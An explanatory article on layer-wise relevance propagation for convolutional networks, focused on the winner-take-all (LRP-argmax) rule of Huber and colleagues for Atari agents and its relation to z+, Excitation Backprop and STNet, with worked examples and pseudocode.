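# Winner-take-all relevance propagation and sparse saliency maps in convolutional networks

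## What is relevance propagation, and why would anyone want a sparser map?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a trained neural network. Given a photograph and the network's score for the class "boat", an LRP method divides the score among the units of the layer below, then divides those shares among the units of the next layer down, and so on until it reaches the pixels. The pixelsʼ shares can be drawn as a saliency map, an image that shows how much each pixel counted towards the score. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the family. Its members differ in the rule each unit uses to divide its share among the units below.

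Most of these rules are dense, meaning they divide a unit's relevance among many or all of its inputs. *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Huber, Schiller and André, 2019) proposed a sparse rule for agents that play Atari games. This winner-take-all rule passes all of a unit's relevance to the one input that contributed most, so the finished map marks few pixels. Dense rules follow the network's own arithmetic quite closely, and it is hard to see why anyone would want a sparser map without knowing how they work.

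### Convolutional networks

A colour image enters a convolutional network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. A convolutional layer slides a small window over the grid, often three or five pixels wide. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the window by a set of weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The layer uses the same weights at every position, so a set that responds to vertical edges responds to them anywhere in the picture. The results from one set of weights form a channel, and a layer computes many channels. A unit is one channel's value at one position.

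The sum then passes through an activation function, usually the rectified linear unit or ReLU, max(0, *t*), which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Many networks also contain max-pooling layers, which shrink the grid by keeping only the largest activation in each small block (two by two, say). *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) describes the standard arrangement as several blocks of convolution, ReLU and pooling, followed by fully connected layers, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the layer below, and a last layer with one output per class. The Atari network that Huber and colleagues started from has three convolutional and two fully connected layers, and its outputs estimate how good each possible action is.

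The receptive field of a unit is the patch of the image that can affect it. With three-by-three windows that move one pixel at a time, a first-layer unit covers three by three pixels and a second-layer unit five by five, and pooling widens the patch faster. The number of direct inputs to a unit grows with the number of channels in the layer below. A three-by-three window over 64 channels gives each unit 576 inputs, and a dense rule may pass a share of the relevance to all of them, at every layer.

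### Contribution is not sensitivity

An older kind of saliency map uses the gradient to mark the pixels where a small change would alter the output most. LRP instead measures how much each pixel contributed to the output. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) shows the difference on a linear classifier, whose output is the sum of pixel values times weights. A pixel contributes its value times its weight, but its sensitivity is the squared weight, so a pixel with a value of zero can have high sensitivity while adding nothing to the output. In the paper's photograph of a scooter, the LRP map marks the scooter, while the gradient map marks stretches of empty street because painting motorbike-like shapes there would raise the score.

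### The two equations

Write *a*<sub>j</sub> for the activation of unit *j* in one layer and *w*<sub>jk</sub> for the weight that connects it to unit *k* in the layer above. The product *a*<sub>j</sub>*w*<sub>jk</sub> is the contribution of *j* to *k*. During the backward pass unit *k* holds relevance *R*<sub>k</sub>, its share of the explained output, and sends a message *R*<sub>j←k</sub> to each input *j*. Bach and colleagues require two things of these messages. A unit's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives:

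$$R_j = \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k}$$

And the messages a unit sends add up to the relevance it holds, a property known as conservation:

$$\sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k$$

Everything else about the totals follows from these. Add up the conservation equation over all units *k* of the upper layer. The right-hand side becomes the total relevance of that layer, and the left-hand side becomes the sum of every message between the two layers. Now group the same messages by the unit that receives them instead of the unit that sends them. By the first equation each group is some *R*<sub>j</sub>, so the sum of all messages is also the total relevance of the lower layer:

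$$\sum_k R_k = \sum_k \sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = \sum_j \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k} = \sum_j R_j$$

The backward pass begins with a single output unit, whose relevance is the output *f*(*x*). The relevances in every layer below therefore sum to *f*(*x*), including those of the pixels. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to an electrical circuit, where current is conserved at each junction, so the current entering at one end equals the current leaving at the other.

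Neither equation includes activations or weights, though, which is a serious gap. Bach and colleagues present LRP as a set of constraints that many different algorithms can satisfy, and they warn that satisfying them does not make a map meaningful. A rule that sent all relevance to a randomly chosen input would conserve it perfectly, so the content of an explanation has to come from the message rule.

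### One unit, two dense rules

Suppose an output unit has a bias of zero and four inputs that contribute 4, 3, 2 and −1. The contributions sum to 8, and ReLU leaves that unchanged, so the unit's activation is 8. Because it is the output unit, its relevance is also 8.

The signed proportional rule, the first that Bach and colleagues propose for neural networks, divides relevance in proportion to the contributions, signs included:

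$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}} \, R_k$$

Here the denominator and the relevance are both 8, so the rule simply returns the contributions. The z+ rule first sets negative contributions to zero and then divides in proportion to the rest:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_i (a_i w_{ik})^+} \, R_k$$

The positive contributions sum to 9, so each of the three inputs receives eight ninths of what it contributed. The last column of the table shows a third option, division by absolute size, which Bach and colleagues use as a warning.

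| Contribution | Signed proportional rule | z+ rule | Division by absolute size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.56 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.67 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.78 | 1.6 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |

All three columns of messages sum to 8, apart from rounding. But dividing by absolute size gives the fourth input positive relevance even though it lowered the sum, so a reader of the map would mistake it for evidence in favour of the output.

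The signed rule avoids that mistake but has a different weakness. Suppose the fourth contribution changes from −1 to −8.9, so that the sum is only 0.1, while the unit's relevance stays at 8. This can happen inside a network because a unit's relevance comes from the layers above and need not equal its activation. The messages become 320, 240, 160 and −712, which still add up to 8 but are useless as shares. Bach and colleagues note that these messages have no upper bound, and propose the epsilon rule, which adds a small stabilising term to the denominator but absorbs some relevance. The z+ rule doesn't need this fix here, because it returns 3.56, 2.67, 1.78 and 0 exactly as before. This is also a weakness, since its messages stay the same even when a negative contribution grows large enough to cancel nearly all of the unit's activation.

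Samek and colleagues justify the z+ rule, which can look like an arbitrary truncation, with a derivation they call deep Taylor decomposition. The derivation shrinks the positively contributing inputs by the same factor, leaving the others alone, until the unit's output reaches zero. In the example, this happens when the three positive contributions have fallen to a ninth of their size, because they then sum to 1 and cancel the −1. They have lost 3.56, 2.67 and 1.78, and the fourth input has not changed. These losses are the messages of the z+ rule. Samek and colleagues also point out that Excitation Backprop, a method with a different origin, uses the same rule.

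When a unit has a bias, the signed rule conserves relevance among the inputs only approximately. If the example unit had a bias of 2, its activation and relevance would be 10, but the inputs would still receive 4, 3, 2 and −1, and the remaining 2 would stay with the bias. Huber and colleagues restore conservation by leaving the bias out of their z+ rule. They also say that LRP in general never produces negative relevance, but the table shows that this holds for the z+ rule and not for the signed one.

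### The complaint against dense maps

Huber and colleagues object that saliency maps "cover every possible cause for a prediction" and so highlight very diverse parts of the input. In their example from the game MsPacman, the z+ map marks nearly all the objects in the maze. They grant that this may help someone who wants to improve the agent, but they have readers without a machine-learning background in mind and think it distracts from the areas that influenced the decision most.

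LRP researchers had encountered diffuse maps before. Montavon and colleagues observe that fully connected layers tend to spread relevance over too many units, and they suggest reintroducing negative relevance when a map is too diffuse. The alpha-beta rule does this by multiplying the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, with α − β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z+ rule. At α = 2 and β = 1, the example unit sends 7.11, 5.33, 3.56 and −8, and Montavon and colleagues report that a non-zero β makes image maps sparser in practice. A dense rule can therefore sharpen its map somewhat without choosing winners. The original LRP method also already chose winners at max-pooling layers, where it passed all relevance to the most activated unit in the pool.

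Huber and colleagues add an argument from psychology. They rely on Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review that draws on more than 250 publications about how people explain things to one another. One of its main findings is that explanations are selected. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and they are good at picking one or two causes out of very many. Huber and colleagues reason that a selective map should therefore serve people better than one that shows everything.

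The finding supports selection of some kind, but it gives much less support to selection by size of contribution, which is the winner-take-all rule's only criterion. Miller stresses that people select in a biased manner, and that they usually want to know why one thing happened *instead of* another. An LRP map explains one output without comparing it to an alternative. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) similarly argues that a feature's relevance depends on the listener's interests and expectations as well as on its statistical weight. A driver who asks why an agent steered left may want to hear about the unusual car, even if the edge of the road contributed more to the sum.

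Most of the evidence Miller reviews concerns everyday explanation, which he describes as part of a conversation, where listing forty causes is impractical. A picture can hold more, and *Explainable AI* (2017), which Miller wrote with colleagues, concedes that visualisation might be a powerful way to show many causes at once. It still recommends selecting among them when a causal chain has more than a handful. A saliency map probably falls between the two cases because it has thousands of pixels, but a viewer may well group them into a few objects.

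### Fidelity and readability

A propagation rule can make maps easier to read while misrepresenting the network, so fidelity and readability are separate demands. Fidelity is how well a map reflects what the network's output depends on, and it can be tested without people. Montavon and colleagues, for instance, black out the regions that a map ranks highest and record how quickly the network's score falls. Readability is how well people can draw correct conclusions from a map, so testing it requires people.

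A map can do well on faithfulness and badly on readability, or the reverse. An exact list of 576 shares may be perfectly faithful, yet a beginner may learn nothing from it. In the four-input example, a map that marked only the first input would be very easy to take in, but it would omit the second input, whose removal would lower the activation from 8 to 5. Because the definition of readability includes the word "correct", a sparse map that looks clean but leaves viewers confident and mistaken is not readable, however much they like it.

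How much each demand matters depends on who or what uses the relevance scores. Much of the work on LRP in 2025 and 2026 concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and in this work another program often uses the scores. *RelP* (2025) applies LRP's propagation rules to the search for the internal components that produce a given behaviour in a language model, where plain gradients become noisy. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) computes relevance scores for individual tokens while the model runs, to reduce false statements about its input. Such scores don't need to be easy for a person to read. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) argues that once other procedures build on attribution, the known faults of saliency methods can become faults of those procedures too.

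LRP methods are still being developed, partly at Fraunhofer HHI and the Technische Universität Berlin, where several of LRP's inventors worked. Transformers contain operations, such as normalisation and the softmax in attention, that break conservation under the older rules, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that the newer rules have neglected the relevance of a token's position. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines cases where LRP disagrees with the result of removing an input and measuring the change. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the graph of operations that an automatic-differentiation library records, so a new architecture does not need its own implementation. *Playing the Network Backward* still includes two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, in its experiments. One of the settings it introduces, a "temperature", concentrates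 relevance on the dominant inputs when lowered.

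## How does the winner-take-all rule work, step by step?

The winner-take-all rule keeps LRP's backward pass and changes only how a unit divides its relevance. Where the z+ rule gives every positive contributor a share, the rule of Huber and colleagues gives everything to the largest:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \begin{cases} R_k & \text{if } j = \arg\max_i \, a_i w_{ik} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

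The operator arg max returns the position of the largest value in a list, hence the name LRP-argmax. The example unit from the previous section, with relevance 8 and contributions of 4, 3, 2 and −1, now sends 8, 0, 0 and 0. It would send the same messages if the second contribution were 3.99, because the formula does not depend on how much larger the top contribution is than the others.

Like the paper's version of the z+ rule, the formula leaves out the bias and the activation function. This mostly doesn't affect which input wins. The bias is added to the whole sum, so it cannot change which input contributed most.

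A unit can be the winner for several units above it, and it then receives the relevance of all of them. Suppose two upper units hold relevances of 5 and 3 and share the inputs A, B and C.

| Input | Contribution to first unit (relevance 5) | Contribution to second unit (relevance 3) | Relevance under z+ | Relevance under winner-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 3.39 | 5 |
| B | 3.9 | 0.5 | 2.90 | 0 |
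| C | 0 | 2 | 1.71 | 3 |

Both rules pass down a total relevance of 8. B ranks second under the z+ rule but receives none under the winner-take-all rule, because it narrowly loses to A at the first unit. C overtakes B by winning at the second unit. The winner-take-all rule can therefore change the order of the important inputs, as well as remove the small values from a z+ map.

Besides the psychological argument for selective explanations, Huber and colleagues had a technical motive. Earlier work had indicated that game-playing agents attend mainly to whole objects, such as cars or balls, and they wanted maps that reflect this. They took the idea of following winners from CNN Fixations, an earlier method that records the winners' positions, and added amounts of relevance. However, the formula doesn't refer to objects. It selects a winner separately for each unit, so two units that respond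 to the same car may have winners in different parts of it.

### Conservation holds for any choice of recipient

Huber and colleagues show that their rule conserves relevance. Unit *k* sends only one nonzero message, which equals *R*<sub>k</sub>, so its messages add up to *R*<sub>k</sub>.

This proof does not depend on the recipient having made the largest contribution. It also holds for a rule that picks the smallest, which in the four-input example would send 0, 0, 0 and 8 and credit the whole output to the one input that lowered it. In the Atari network, a unit in the third convolutional layer has 576 inputs and each of those has 512 inputs, so there are 294,912 routes by which its relevance could travel down two layers to a single unit. All of them conserve relevance, so conservation is no evidence that the winner-take-all route is the right one.

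The authors also value conservation because it lets a reader compare maps from different moments of a game. In his dissertation, *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huber (2024) argues that the intensity of a map reflects the agent's confidence and can help people decide whether to trust it. "Confidence" seems too strong, because the output being explained is a Q-value, the agent's estimate of the future reward it will collect if it takes a given action now. An agent that values two actions at 50 and 49.9 gets a bright map for the first, although it barely prefers that action. With values of 5 and 1, the preference is clear, but the map for the first action is a tenth as bright. Total brightness is useful because it shows how many points the agent expects, but it doesn't measure how sure the agent is of its move.

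### From the action's value down to the pixels

The full method uses the winner-take-all rule for only two of its five steps. Following them requires the dimensions of the network, which Huber gives in his dissertation. The input is a stack of the last four game frames, each greyscale and 84 by 84 pixels, so that the agent can see which way things are moving. The first convolutional layer has 32 channels and an eight-by-eight window that moves four pixels at a time. The second has 64 channels and a four-by-four window that moves two positions at a time, and the third has 64 channels and a three-by-three window that moves one. The network has no pooling, but these larger moves in the first two layers shrink the grid from 84 positions a side to 21 and then to 11. The third layer's 7,744 units feed a fully connected layer of 256 units, which feeds one output per action.

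| Step | Rule | Inputs per unit | Recipients per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen action's output to fully connected layer | z+ | 256 | up to 256 |
| Fully connected layer to third convolutional layer | z+ | 7,744 | up to 7,744 |
| Third to second convolutional layer | winner-take-all | 576 | 1 |
| Second to first convolutional layer | winner-take-all | 512 | 1 |
| First convolutional layer to pixels | z+ | 256 | up to 256 |

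The backward pass starts at the output unit for the action being explained, with that action's Q-value as its relevance. The two dense steps at the top distribute this relevance over the units of the third convolutional layer according to how much each contributed. If the winner-take-all rule were applied from the output instead, each step would pass all the relevance to a single unit, and the explanation would end at one unit of the first convolutional layer, which covers only a patch of eight by eight pixels.

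The two winner-take-all steps then narrow the location. A unit in the third convolutional layer has a receptive field of 36 by 36 (1,296) pixels. Its relevance goes to one unit in the second layer and from there to one unit in the first, whose window covers 64 of those pixels. So each third-layer unit that receives relevance from the fully connected layers passes it to about a twentieth of its receptive field. Many units may send their relevance to the same patch.

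The choice of winner depends only on activations and weights, which are fixed once the agent has processed a screen. The routes through the convolutional layers are therefore the same for every action. (The shares of the z+ rule are fixed in the same way.) Maps for "left" and "right" can differ only in how much relevance the fully connected layers place at the start of each route, and this difference seems to be too small to tell the actions apart. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, conclude from tests with randomised weights that the maps do not discriminate between classes (for an agent, between actions), because the method does not analyse the fully connected layers sufficiently.

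### Why the last step is dense again

If the winner-take-all rule were applied all the way down to the input, each unit of the first convolutional layer would mark one of the 256 values in its window, which is a single pixel in a single frame. Huber and colleagues rejected this because the resulting maps had only a few marked points. They also considered marking the whole window of every unit that holds relevance, but this hides the differences inside the window.

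Suppose the inputs in the four-input example are pixels. The winner-take-all rule gives them relevances of 8, 0, 0 and 0. Dividing the relevance evenly across the window gives each pixel 2, including the one that lowered the sum. The z+ rule gives them 3.56, 2.67, 1.78 and 0, which keeps the differences and leaves out the negative contributor. Huber and colleagues chose the z+ rule for this step.

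Huber and colleagues modeled their method on guided Grad-CAM, which combines two analyses of the same network. Grad-CAM uses gradients in the fully connected layers to find which regions of the last convolutional layer mattered for a class. Guided backpropagation runs a modified gradient back to the input and produces a detailed map of pixels. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the two maps point by point, so detail remains only inside the relevant regions. In Huber and colleagues' method, the z+ rule in the fully connected layers corresponds to Grad-CAM, the z+ rule at the pixels corresponds to guided backpropagation, and the winner-take-all steps link the two.

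The analogy is loose because in guided Grad-CAM the detailed map comes from a second pass through the entire network, while here the detail comes from the first convolutional layer alone. The relevance each pixel in a patch receives depends on that layer's filters, which typically respond to simple features like edges. The layers above determine how much relevance reaches a patch and through which channels, but not how each channel's share is divided among the pixels. But chaining the steps keeps the total relevance equal to the Q-value, which multiplying two maps would not do.

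The dense last step also affects how the maps look. A black pixel has the value zero, so the z+ rule never marks it, and on a dark background only the visible objects can be highlighted. This may partly explain why a map can trace the outline of a spaceship so neatly. It also means that an empty gap the agent has learned to steer into will stay dark, even if the gap was the reason for the move.

### The algorithm in pseudocode

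The following pseudocode describes the method for a network with a single fully connected branch. It uses `+=` because a unit adds up the messages from all the units it feeds.

```
run the network on the screen and store all activations a
set all relevances R to 0
R[output unit of the action] = Q-value of the action

for each layer, from the output down to the first convolutional layer:
    for each unit k in the layer with R[k] not equal to 0:
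        for each input j of k:
            c[j] = a[j] * w[j,k]

        if the layer is the second or third convolutional layer:
            winner = the j with the largest c[j]
            R[winner] += R[k]
        else:
            total = sum of max(0, c[j]) over all j
            for each input j of k:
                R[j] += R[k] * max(0, c[j]) / total

return R for the pixels
```

Huber and colleagues first wrote the method for OpenAI's baselines library, which supplied their agents. A later public version builds on iNNvestigate, a toolbox of explanation methods for Keras networks. It wraps a trained model in an analyser object, which returns a saliency map for any input.

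Two lines of the pseudocode hide decisions that the published formula does not make, so they fall to whoever writes the code.

If the first two inputs of a unit with relevance 8 tie, each contributing 4, a literal reading of the formula could send 8 to both, turning 8 into 16. The code has to pick one input or divide the 8 between them. NumPy, a numerical library for Python, returns the first, while TensorFlow's documentation does not guarantee which position its own function returns. Exact ties between positive contributions are probably rare in a trained network, since its weights are seldom equal to the last decimal place. When they do occur, picking the first input favours whichever position or channel the library stores first, an order unrelated to the game.

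A more serious problem arises when a unit has no positive contributions. For example, a unit might have contributions of −1, −2, −2 and −3 and a bias of 10. The contributions sum to −8, so the unit's activation is 2, and it can pass a signal upwards and receive relevance on the way back. The winner-take-all formula sends all of that relevance to the input that contributed −1, because −1 is the largest contribution. The map then shows that input as supporting evidence, even though it reduced the unit's activation.

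ReLU sets many activations to exactly zero, and an inactive input contributes zero, which is larger than any negative number. If the example unit had one inactive input, that input would win and receive the relevance, even though it sent no signal. In the next step, the rule would select a winner among that input's own inputs and pass the relevance on. Huber's network also pads each grid with zeros so that the window fits at the border. Code that includes this padding in the comparison could send the relevance to a position outside the grid, where it disappears.

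The z+ rule is undefined for the same units because its denominator is zero. An implementation can drop the relevance or add a small constant to the denominator, which has the same effect. Relevance is then not conserved, but the pixels do not receive unwarranted relevance. One could treat the winner-take-all steps the same way by sending relevance only to a winner whose contribution is positive. This seems better for maps meant to show evidence in favour of an action, and it is consistent with how Huber and colleagues treat a similar case at the top of the network.

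### Splitting relevance in a dueling network

That case arises because the agents in the 2019 experiments do not have a single fully connected branch. They use a dueling network, in which two branches read the output of the last convolutional layer. The value branch has one output, *S*(*s*), an estimate of how good the current state *s* of the game is whatever the agent does. The advantage branch has one output per action, *A*(*s*, *a*), an estimate of how much better action *a* is than the alternatives. With *N* available actions, the network combines them into a Q-value:

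$$Q(s,a) = S(s) + A(s,a) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A(s,a_i)$$

Running LRP on each branch separately would break conservation, because the two sets of relevances would not add up to *Q*(*s*, *a*). Huber and colleagues instead treat the last two terms together as the contribution of the advantage branch, that is, the action's advantage minus the average advantage of all actions. They then apply the z+ rule to the two contributions. Writing *S*<sup>+</sup> for the value and *A*<sup>+</sup> for the adjusted advantage, each with negative numbers set to zero, the messages are:

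$$R_{S \leftarrow Q} = \frac{S^+}{S^+ + A^+}\,Q(s,a) \qquad\qquad R_{A \leftarrow Q} = \frac{A^+}{S^+ + A^+}\,Q(s,a)$$

From there the z+ rule continues down each branch to the last convolutional layer. The saliency map shows the relevance from the two branches in separate colours, red for the value of the state and green for the advantage of the action. This is meant to let a viewer see whether a ghost in Pacman raised or lowered the agent's estimate of the whole situation, or supported a particular move. It works when both contributions are positive, but the other combinations give less sensible results.

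| Value | Adjusted advantage | Q-value | Message to value branch | Message to advantage branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | −2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| −5 | 1 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| −3 | −1 | −4 | none | none |

In the second row, the advantage branch lowers the action's Q-value, so it receives no relevance. The value branch receives 8 instead of its full 10, which keeps the total equal to the Q-value.

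In the last row, both contributions are negative. The denominator is zero, and Huber and colleagues propagate no relevance because there is no evidence in favour of the prediction. The resulting blank map seems reasonable, although it sums to 0 while the Q-value is −4. Users will seldom see this case, because an agent that follows its own estimates picks the action with the highest Q-value. That action also has the highest advantage, which cannot be below the average. A blank map can therefore appear only when someone asks about an action the agent did not prefer, or when all the advantages are equal and the value is not positive.

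The third row can occur for the agent's preferred action, a case the paper does not discuss. The state looks bad but the action is the best available, so the advantage branch contributed +1. The formula then multiplies that branch's share, which is 100%, by a Q-value of −4. The branch receives negative relevance even though it raised the Q-value, and the z+ rule carries the minus sign down to the pixels. This contradicts the paper's claim that its maps contain no negative relevance. The problem should matter little in Pacman, where the score never falls and good estimates of future reward are positive. In a game that takes points away, the maps could have the wrong sign.

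The rule also misses how the other actions affect the average advantage, which is subtracted from the chosen action's advantage. Suppose there are four actions, each with an advantage of 1, so the chosen action's adjusted advantage is 0. If the other three advantages fall to −3, the average becomes −2 and the chosen action's adjusted advantage rises to 3, although its own output hasn't changed. Relevance enters the advantage branch only through the chosen action's output unit, so the rule credits the pixels that supported that unit. A wall that made the other three moves pointless may receive no relevance for doing so. This is unfortunate because the comparison with other actions is the part of the calculation closest to the contrastive questions people usually ask.

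Huber and colleagues say that with the dueling extension their method works on every current DQN-based agent, because no other improvement to the DQN changes the architecture considerably. This holds for improvements that concern only training, but it is less clear for Rainbow, the combined agent they cite as the state of the art. Rainbow's network outputs a probability distribution over possible returns for each action instead of a single Q-value, so the split at the top would need another rule to handle it.

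## Which other methods follow winners, and how are they related to dense rules?

Tracing an output back through its winners is older than LRP and comes from research on human vision. In 1995 Tsotsos and colleagues published Selective Tuning, a model of how people attend to one part of a scene. According to *Bridging Cognitive Programs and Machine Learning* (2018), the model covers both eye movements and shifts of attention while the eyes stay still. It was meant to predict how the visual system behaves during a task, not to explain a classifier.

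In Selective Tuning, an image passes up through a pyramid of layers, and the model then works back down from a chosen output unit. The inputs to that unit compete, the model suppresses the losers, and the competition repeats among the inputs of the winners. This leaves a trail from the output to a region of the image. The resulting map is binary because each unit is either on the trail or off it.

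### Excitation Backprop draws its winners at random

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, replaced this fixed competition with a lottery. Their method starts at an output unit and picks one of its inputs at random, then one of that input's own inputs, and so on down the network. An input's chance of winning is proportional to its positive contribution:

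$$p_{jk} = \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_i (a_i w_{ik})^+}$$

For the unit with contributions of 4, 3, 2 and −1, the chances are 4/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 0. A unit's value in the finished map is the probability that such a walk passes through it.

The z+ rule uses the same fraction to divide relevance, and a short derivation shows that the two methods produce the same map. Suppose each unit sends all its relevance to one input, as under the winner-take-all rule, but draws that input with the probabilities above. The relevance that unit *k* holds depends only on draws made higher up, so it is independent of *k*'s own draw. The expected message from *k* to *j* is therefore *p*<sub>jk</sub> times the expected relevance of *k*. Adding up the messages that *j* receives gives:

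$$\mathbb{E}[R_j] = \sum_k p_{jk}\,\mathbb{E}[R_k] = \sum_k \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_i (a_i w_{ik})^+}\,\mathbb{E}[R_k]$$

This is the z+ rule with expected relevances in place of relevances. Both passes start with *f*(*x*) at the output unit, so they agree layer by layer down to the input. (Zhang and colleagues start with a probability of 1 instead, which only changes the scale.) In the example, the unit sends its relevance of 8 to the first input in four draws out of nine, for an average of 3.56, which is the same message as under the z+ rule.

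So a z+ map is the average of many sparse maps, each made by following one winner per unit. LRP-argmax produces only the sparse map in which the most likely winner is followed at every unit. For the example unit, that winner is always the first input, although five draws in nine would go to the second or third.

Zhang and colleagues calculate each unit's probability of winning exactly, layer by layer, in a single backward pass, so they don't need to sample winners at random. If a unit has no positive contributions, they set its outgoing probabilities to zero and the signal stops there.

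Excitation Backprop matches the z+ rule under two conditions, one of which concerns the bias. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, call LRP equivalent to Excitation Backprop when every layer uses the rule with α = 1 and β = 0. But their formula for that rule adds any positive bias to the denominator. If the example unit had a bias of 2, the denominator would be 11 instead of 9, and the inputs would receive only 6.55 of the unit's relevance of 8. Excitation Backprop would still pass on the full amount. The two methods are equal only if the z+ rule leaves out the bias, as Huber and colleagues' version does.

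The other condition is that activations are not negative. Excitation Backprop excludes every connection with a negative weight, but the z+ rule would count such a connection if its input were also negative, because the product is positive. ReLU prevents negative activations inside the network. Pixel values can still be negative, because many image classifiers first subtract an average value from each pixel, so Zhang and colleagues stop their pass before it reaches the pixels.

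### Why Zhang and colleagues gave up the fixed winner

They made the change because the deterministic competition, they argue, can only produce binary maps, while graded maps can capture subtle differences between outputs. This objection is fair to Selective Tuning but weaker against LRP-argmax, whose dense steps and merging routes produce graded maps.

Maps with graded values can also look similar for different outputs. Zhang and colleagues show a picture of an elephant and a zebra in which the ordinary Excitation Backprop map for "elephant" also highlights the zebra. Their contrastive variant fixes this by adding a "non-elephant" unit with the same inputs as the elephant unit but the opposite sign on every weight, so anything that counted against "elephant" counts in favour of "non-elephant". They take one step down from each unit, subtract the non-elephant result from the elephant result,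 and continue the pass with the differences. At the end they set negative values to zero.

Suppose the elephant unit has three inputs, which respond to trunks, legs and stripes.

| Input | Contribution to "elephant" | Probability from "elephant" | Probability from "non-elephant" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trunk | 6 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Legs | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Stripes | −4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

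Suppose also that the trunk unit gets all its input from the elephant, the stripes unit from the zebra, and the legs unit equally from both. The ordinary map then gives the elephant 0.875 and the zebra 0.125. In the contrastive pass, the elephant still gets 0.875, while the zebra gets 0.125 from the legs unit and −1 from the stripes unit. The final step sets the zebra's total of −0.875 to zero.

Each column of probabilities adds up to 1, so the differences in the last column add up to zero. Some positive values must therefore remain unless the two columns are identical. The zero sum also means that conservation no longer holds for the contrastive map, so its total brightness doesn't reflect the size of the output.

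The variant comes closer than a standard LRP map to answering the contrastive questions that Miller says people usually ask. It still compares "elephant" with all the evidence against it rather than with a particular alternative such as "zebra". That second comparison is also possible because the whole pass is linear in its starting values, so it can start from any weighted combination of outputs, including one output minus another.

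This linearity also holds without the lottery, because LRP-argmax follows the same routes for every action and would send subtracted relevance down them too. One could subtract one action's relevance from another's in the fully connected layers of the Atari network and follow winners from there. Relevance common to both actions would cancel before it reached the convolutional layers, which might help with maps that look the same for every action.

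A contrastive map may not mark the object a viewer expects from the class name. In *Excitation Backprop for RNNs*, Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2017) extended excitation backprop to networks that process video. For a clip labelled "surfing", the ordinary map highlighted the surfer and the contrastive map highlighted the waves. For a basketball dunk, the contrastive map highlighted the hoop. The contrastive maps therefore did worse when Bargal and colleagues tested how often a map's brightest point fell on the person. They argue that the person is of little help in classifying the clip, because people appear in the other classes too. If they are right, the test penalised the contrastive map for highlighting what distinguished the class.

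### STNet keeps as many winners as it needs

*STNet* (Biparva and Tsotsos, 2017) brought Selective Tuning into convolutional networks and kept it deterministic. The method can keep several winners for each unit, and negative contributions affect how many it keeps.

For each unit on the trail, STNet adds up the negative contributions, then adds the positive ones from largest to smallest until the total rises just above zero. The inputs whose positive contributions it added are the winners. Biparva and Tsotsos describe this as preserving the unit's activity, though it only keeps the sum positive and not at its original size. In the example, the contribution of 4 outweighs the −1, so there is a single winner. A stronger negative contribution can produce more winners.

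After a grouping step, described below, STNet divides the signal among the winners in proportion to their contributions. If the grouping step removes none of them, a unit with a relevance of 8 sends these messages:

| Contributions | Winners | Messages under STNet | Messages under z+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, −1 | 4 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 3.56, 2.67, 1.78, 0 |
| 4, 3, 2, −5 | 4 and 3 | 4.57, 3.43, 0, 0 | 3.56, 2.67, 1.78, 0 |
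| 4, 3, 2, −8.9 | 4, 3 and 2 | 3.56, 2.67, 1.78, 0 | 3.56, 2.67, 1.78, 0 |

STNet sends the same messages as LRP-argmax in the top row and the same messages as the z+ rule in the bottom row. It spreads the signal more widely when the unit needed more of its inputs to stay active, which seems sensible. The messages add up to 8 in every row, so conservation holds.

The grouping step comes between choosing the winners and dividing the signal. In convolutional layers, STNet groups the winners into connected regions and keeps only the highest-scoring one. The score is a weighted mix of a region's total contribution and its number of units. Biparva and Tsotsos gave contribution a weight of 0.2 and size a weight of 0.8 in all three networks they tested. Units in a fully connected layer have no positions, so there STNet keeps the winners whose contributions are unusually large. Biparva and Tsotsos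 tuned the strictness of this selection for each network.

Biparva and Tsotsos tested STNet by drawing a box around the region it selected in each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs and comparing the box with the object's true position. On the GoogLeNet network, 38.6% of the boxes were wrong, against 38.7% for Excitation Backprop. This is best read as a tie, because the difference is only about 50 photographs and Biparva and Tsotsos had tuned STNet's settings on 1,000 images from the same validation set. STNet used on average less than 0.3% of the units available to its downward pass, so a very sparse trail can evidently locate an object about as well as a dense map. However, the test does not measure whether the trail included everything the classifier relied on.

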